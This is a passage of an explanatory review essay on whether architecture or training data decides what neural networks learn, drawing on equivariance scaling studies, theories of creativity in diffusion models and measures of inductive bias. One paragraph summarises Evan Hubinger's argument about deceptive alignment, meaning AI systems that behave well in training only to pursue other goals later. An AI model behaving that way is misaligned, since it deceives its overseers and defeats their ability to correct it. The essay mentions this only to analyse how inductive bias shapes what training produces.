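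The factor of 12 is measured in theoretical operations, but the equivariant network used its hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks needing the same number of theoretical operations could differ tenfold in actual training time, which could cancel most of the equivariant network's advantage. They also tested only one problem, with about a millionth of the compute used to train the largest language models of 2024.

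Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger benefit when predicting the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. With up to 34 million training examples, networks with built-in rotational symmetry improved faster than ordinary networks as compute grew, so their lead widened, whether compute was measured in training time or theoretical operations. Adding a loss penalty for breaking the symmetry did not give an ordinary network the same benefit. Averaging its predictions over rotated copies at test time only lowered the error by a roughly constant factor.

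Symmetry may not be the only reason, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks also differ in how many atoms they process at once and how they represent directions. Within one fully equivariant design, richer geometric features alone made the error fall faster.

Built-in symmetry suits photographs less well than either physics problem. Shifting a photograph cuts off part of the scene, and photographers tend to centre their subjects, so position carries some information. Many other useful symmetries, such as one object coming closer while the background stays put, are hard to build into a network. Augmentation can imitate such changes, but according to *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025), it does not reliably make a network's outputs consistent when single objects change size.

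## Does architecture or data decide what a network learns?

Some researchers hold that training data determine nearly everything a network learns, and that architecture only affects how efficiently it learns. Others think the effects of data and architecture can't be separated. Image diffusion models are a good test case because researchers on both sides have run experiments on them.

### The case for data and the replies

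James Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, makes the boldest claim, that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves. Over almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker noticed that nearly every model reached the same point when given enough weights and training time on the same dataset, and that large convolutional diffusion models produced the same images as generators built on vision transformers. Betker concludes that architecture, hyperparameters and optimiser are just means of turning computing power into an approximation of the dataset. The post is a few paragraphs long and reports no measurements.

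Hill (2024), in *The Bittersweet Lesson*, asks why transformers do better on language than recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and have a built-in preference for links between nearby words. Transformers lack this preference, even though words that depend on each other are usually close together. Across many languages, the most common distance is one word, and the median is one or two. Hill argues that any good general model easily learns a frequent pattern, so building it in gains little and may get in the way of learning rare exceptions, such as links across a long sentence.

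Hill wants designers to keep some biases. Self-attention is itself a bias, and it works better on language than fully connected layers alone. Data and computing power will also always be limited. Hill recommends biases that help a network scale, learn or search, and advises against ones that only describe obvious patterns in the data.

By this reasoning, designers need not build locality into image networks. Vision transformers do learn from data which patches are neighbours, as Hill would expect. But convolution did no visible harm even with four billion training images, so the idea that an obvious bias hinders learning has less support.

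*Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) extends Hill's argument by treating bias and data as interchangeable ways to narrow down the possible solutions. Yan's example is optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. Realistic labelled examples are scarce, and the leading networks had a built-in table comparing every patch of one frame with every patch of the other, and a loop that repeatedly refines the estimate. WAFT, a newer method that builds on networks pre-trained on large datasets, does without the table but still needs the loop, since replacing the loop with a single prediction that used the same amount of computation nearly doubled the error.

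An architecture's bias can replace data in this way only if it suits the task. ResNet-18's bias made it need more examples when the label in D(v) lay along a late NAD.

The same dispute arose on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, considers AI systems that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. They behave the same way in training as systems with the intended goals, so Hubinger argues that inductive biases determine which kind training produces. In a simpler example, a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another could tell them apart by either colour or shape, but swapping the colours shows that it always uses colour.

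The commenter TurnTrout replied that such outcomes depend more on data. In this view, networks rely on texture in photographs because random crops remove the outlines of objects, and they reliably learn shape if the crops leave more of the image intact. Hermann and colleagues found that cropping does have an effect, but a smaller one than TurnTrout described.

Hubinger argued that it isn't meaningful to ask whether architecture or data matters more, because both are essential and with only one of them fixed "you can learn essentially any algorithm". That is somewhat exaggerated, but experiments on image networks support the view that both matter. Convolutional networks trained on a single handwritten 7 learned different functions depending on their depth, and the same architecture could fit either true labels or random ones.

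Random crops have features of both data and inductive bias. They change the training images, but they are part of a training procedure that people apply to many datasets. Meta-learned initial weights also combine the two, since they are a bias learned from data on other tasks.

### Different claims about different things

Part of the disagreement arises because the claims are about different things. Betker writes about models that imitate their training data. Hubinger considers inputs unlike the training data, where two rules that agreed in training can give different answers. Hill and Yan write mainly about how much data a network needs to make up for a missing bias. Two networks could therefore agree on ordinary photographs, disagree on photographs with altered textures, and need very different numbers of examples to reach the same accuracy.

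Even on ordinary photographs, Betker's claim needs another condition, because it covers model size and training time but not dataset size. Zhouluo's MLP fitted its training photographs well but was far less accurate on new ones than a ResNet-18 trained on the same set. Architectures can converge only if there is enough data to rule out the solutions on which they differ.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

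A diffusion model learns to recover clean images from copies with added Gaussian noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies the learned denoiser, removing a little noise each time.

The training images alone determine which denoiser has the lowest possible training loss. Apart from a rescaling, its output for a noisy image x at noise level σ is a weighted average of the training images x_i:

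f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose the squared distances from x to two training images are 10 and 12. The nearer image has 2.7 times the weight of the other at σ = 1, and about 67,000 times at σ = 0.3. As the noise shrinks towards zero, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training image, so a model with this denoiser can only reproduce its training images.

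In this limit Betker is right, because any architecture flexible enough to reach the lowest loss would behave identically. But all such models would be useless for making new images. A model that does make new images has not reached the lowest loss, and the formula does not explain how it falls short.

### New images from locality and equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that locality and translation equivariance keep convolutional networks from reaching the minimum. They worked out the best possible denoiser under each restriction:

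- With equivariance alone, the model can generate only training images and shifted copies of them.
- With locality alone, each pixel compares its neighbourhood with the patches at the same place in the training images. Distant parts of the new image can then come from different training images.
- With both, each pixel can also use patches from anywhere in the training images.

With both restrictions, the formula is still a weighted average, but each pixel has its own weights, and the distance in the exponent covers only the patch around that pixel. The finished image is a mosaic in which every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles that pixel's surroundings.

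Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one black image and one white image. The perfect denoiser can generate only those two images. A local denoiser with 3 by 3 patches can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. An image 32 pixels wide that wraps around at the edges can have about 4.9 million arrangements of such stripes, and other patterns are also allowed.

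To test the theory, the researchers trained two kinds of convolutional networks without attention, ResNets and U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them back to image size. The researchers ran the theory and the network from the same noise and compared the two finished images using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives median r² values.

| Data set | ResNet | U-Net |
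|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

For CIFAR-10, the paper's abstract gives 0.95. The theory also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms a leg without information about how many already exist.

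The theory was less accurate for a U-Net with self-attention, which can combine information from the whole image. The theory's median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. The network's output often looked like the theory's jumbled mosaic reworked into a recognisable object.

The results on faces show that data and architecture interact. Both networks trained on the same faces, but the theory described the U-Net better without equivariance and the ResNet better with it. Each output pixel of the ResNet can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels, so the network has no information about absolute position except near the borders. In the U-Net, each output pixel can depend on the whole 32 by 32 image. The U-Net apparently used position on faces, where eyes and mouths are always in similar places, but not on the other datasets.

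### Locality from pixel correlations

Kamb and Ganguli's theory does not predict the size of the patches, so they measured it in the trained networks, where the patches shrank as the noise decreased. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue that the patch sizes come from the training images. They point out that a U-Net can generally use the whole image, so convolution does not force it to be as local as it is.

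Their explanation uses the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that is linear. It expresses the image in terms of the principal components of the training data and shrinks each component by the factor

λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the variance of the training images along that component and σ² is the variance of the noise. Components that stand out from the noise pass through almost unchanged, while the rest nearly vanish.

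A two-pixel example shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the noise also has a variance of 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If the noise variance is only 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero. In photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones less so, so the filter relies on a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise decreases, even though the calculation doesn't involve convolution.

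Lukoianov and colleagues compared the filter with trained networks by measuring how strongly an output pixel responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, the response patterns of a U-Net, a diffusion transformer and the filter were all similar. On centred photographs of faces, the U-Net's responses differed from pixel to pixel and followed features such as the eyes, rather than staying within a simple neighbourhood.

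The researchers then added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 photograph and trained a new U-Net. Pixels that were far apart but both on the W now varied together. The U-Net's responses took on the shape of the W once the noise was weak enough for the letter to stand out. This is strong evidence that correlations in the data can change which pixels affect a network's output, even when its architecture stays the same.

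Finally, they replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions taken from the Wiener filter and checked how well each method predicted a trained U-Net's images. The table shows average r² over 128 images. A negative value means the method's predictions were worse than always predicting the mean.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
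| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The regions derived from the data predict the network best on all three datasets. Lukoianov and colleagues also found that adding equivariance did not improve their method. Their statement that a simple linear filter beats the earlier theories is not quite true, because in the revised version of the paper Kamb and Ganguli's method scores slightly better than the filter on CelebA-HQ. In the first version, the filter scored better than that method.

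Kamb and Ganguli's figures of around 0.9 are medians for other networks, with patch sizes calibrated to each one, so the low scores for their method here don't contradict them. Even the best method in the table scores well below the match between two U-Nets that differ only in their random starting weights. Much of the networks' behaviour is therefore still unexplained, especially on MNIST.

The argument from correlations also has a gap. The Wiener filter is the best denoiser only among linear ones. Without that restriction, the best denoiser for the same training images is the one that copies them. Lukoianov and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that training doesn't cover large regions of image space. A new photograph with a little noise lies far from all the noisy training images. There, a trained network keeps the photograph's coarse structure, while the copying denoiser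 returns the nearest training image. But something other than the training images must then determine the network's output in those regions, and by definition that is inductive bias.

### Replies from 2026

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) reply to both papers with an experiment that holds the data fixed. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA photographs and generated faces from the same starting noise.

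| U-Net | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| Standard, three pooling layers | New and fairly realistic |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted |
| Fewer channels | Blurred |
| Circular instead of zero padding | Features no longer tied to their usual positions |

All five networks had access to the same pixel correlations, so these cannot explain the differences between them. Locality cannot explain all of the differences, because the networks with fewer channels or circular padding used neighbourhoods as large as the standard network's. However, Kamb and Ganguli had already predicted that padding would matter, since zeros at the border provide information about position.

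Levine and Weiss also proved that restrictions on a denoiser determine which properties of the data can affect its images. A linear denoiser generates images from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, so any two datasets that share these lead to the same model, however different they look. A polynomial denoiser of degree d depends only on averages of products of up to 2d pixel values, and a local convolutional denoiser depends only on the distribution of patches. Explaining what a network learns by the statistics of its data therefore requires specifying which statistics its architecture can use.

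A fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units reproduced the training faces, while versions with 500 and 100 units produced new but less detailed ones. Levine and Weiss compared the images by eye, and they deliberately used 1,000 photographs, few enough to make copying easy. Their results show that small design changes can matter a great deal when data are scarce, but not how much they matter on a large dataset.

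Larger experiments support Betker's observation. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, cite evidence that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same noise into nearly identical images, across many architectures and training procedures. This can happen even when the models are trained on different halves of a dataset, so copying the same training images can't explain it. The likeliest way to reconcile this with Levine and Weiss is that models agree once they have enough data and a design that suits photographs. Developers have already rejected designs that produce distorted faces.

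Niedoba and colleagues also show that the rival theories have the same mathematical form. Each averages training images, with weights based on selected pixels, and they differ mainly in how they select the pixels. Earlier methods either included a pixel fully or ignored it. Niedoba and colleagues let each pixel's importance vary and fitted it to a trained network, which brought all three methods they tested closer to the network's outputs. This fit cannot show whether locality comes from the architecture or the data, because the trained network already reflects both.

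Locality and equivariance remain useful assumptions for diffusion models that replace pixel values at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) applies them in a formula that weights training patches by how many values differ from the noisy input. The formula closely matched trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the match was worse when the training images covered fewer of the possible patches.

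Complete diffusion transformer systems have a good deal of built-in structure, so their performance does not show that data, rather than architecture, decides what a network learns. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as having no explicit spatial bias and notes that they can match or surpass U-Nets. But it also explains that they usually work on a compressed version of the image produced by a separate convolutional network. They also cut this version into patches and apply the same weights to each.

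*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) uses only U-Nets because comparing architectures in a controlled way is "delicate". It adds that the optimiser selects one of the functions the architecture makes available, so a complete explanation needs to cover both the architecture and the optimiser.

### Whether networks represent images alike

Two networks can give the same outputs but process images differently internally. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, 2024) proposes that the internal representations of capable networks are converging. The researchers gave different networks the same images and compared which images each network represented as most similar. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations more like one another's. The representations of language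 and vision models also became more alike as the models improved, but their similarity reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers left open whether this score indicates strong or weak similarity.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even without any real agreement between representations. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours.

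This is weaker than Betker's claim, because two networks can agree about neighbours and still give different answers for an unusual image. The convergence alone also doesn't show what caused it, since strong vision models often share training data, training methods and parts of their design.

### Measuring inductive bias in bits

If data and bias can replace each other, it would help to measure both in the same unit. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, define the amount of inductive bias a task requires as

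I(ε) = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε)

where P is the probability that a model drawn at random from some broad pool reaches the target error ε. In their experiments, the pool consists of models fitted to the training data. If one in 1,024 of them generalises well enough, the task requires 10 bits of additional bias. Since training has already narrowed the pool, more data should leave fewer bits for the designer to supply.

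Boopathy and colleagues used one pool of nine-layer fully connected networks, trained from different random starts, and another based on a Gaussian kernel, which predicts labels from similar training examples with very few assumptions about images.

| Task | Bits needed, kernel pool | Bits needed, network pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot, one example per class | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

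The smaller numbers for the network pool suggest that choosing any neural network already supplies a large bias. They also show that the number of bits a task requires depends on the pool and the target error.

The larger figures involve enormous extrapolation. A figure of 327 bits means about one network in 10^98 would succeed, and nobody can train enough networks to observe that. Boopathy and colleagues instead trained a limited number, fitted a curve to their test errors and calculated how rare a very low error would be.

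They also estimated how much bias different architectures supply, using each one's published test error as the target. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a fully connected network supplied 0 bits, AlexNet 67.5 and DenseNet 507.1. This ranking looks reasonable, but the estimates reflect augmentation and other training choices as well as architecture, because all of these affect the published errors.

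The CIFAR-10 results are less plausible. AlexNet supplied 0 bits and DenseNet only 7.2. Zero bits would mean that typical fully connected networks in the pool do at least as well as AlexNet, but AlexNet clearly beat an MLP in Zhouluo's direct comparison. For now, counting the examples each architecture needs is a more reliable way to measure how much its bias helps.
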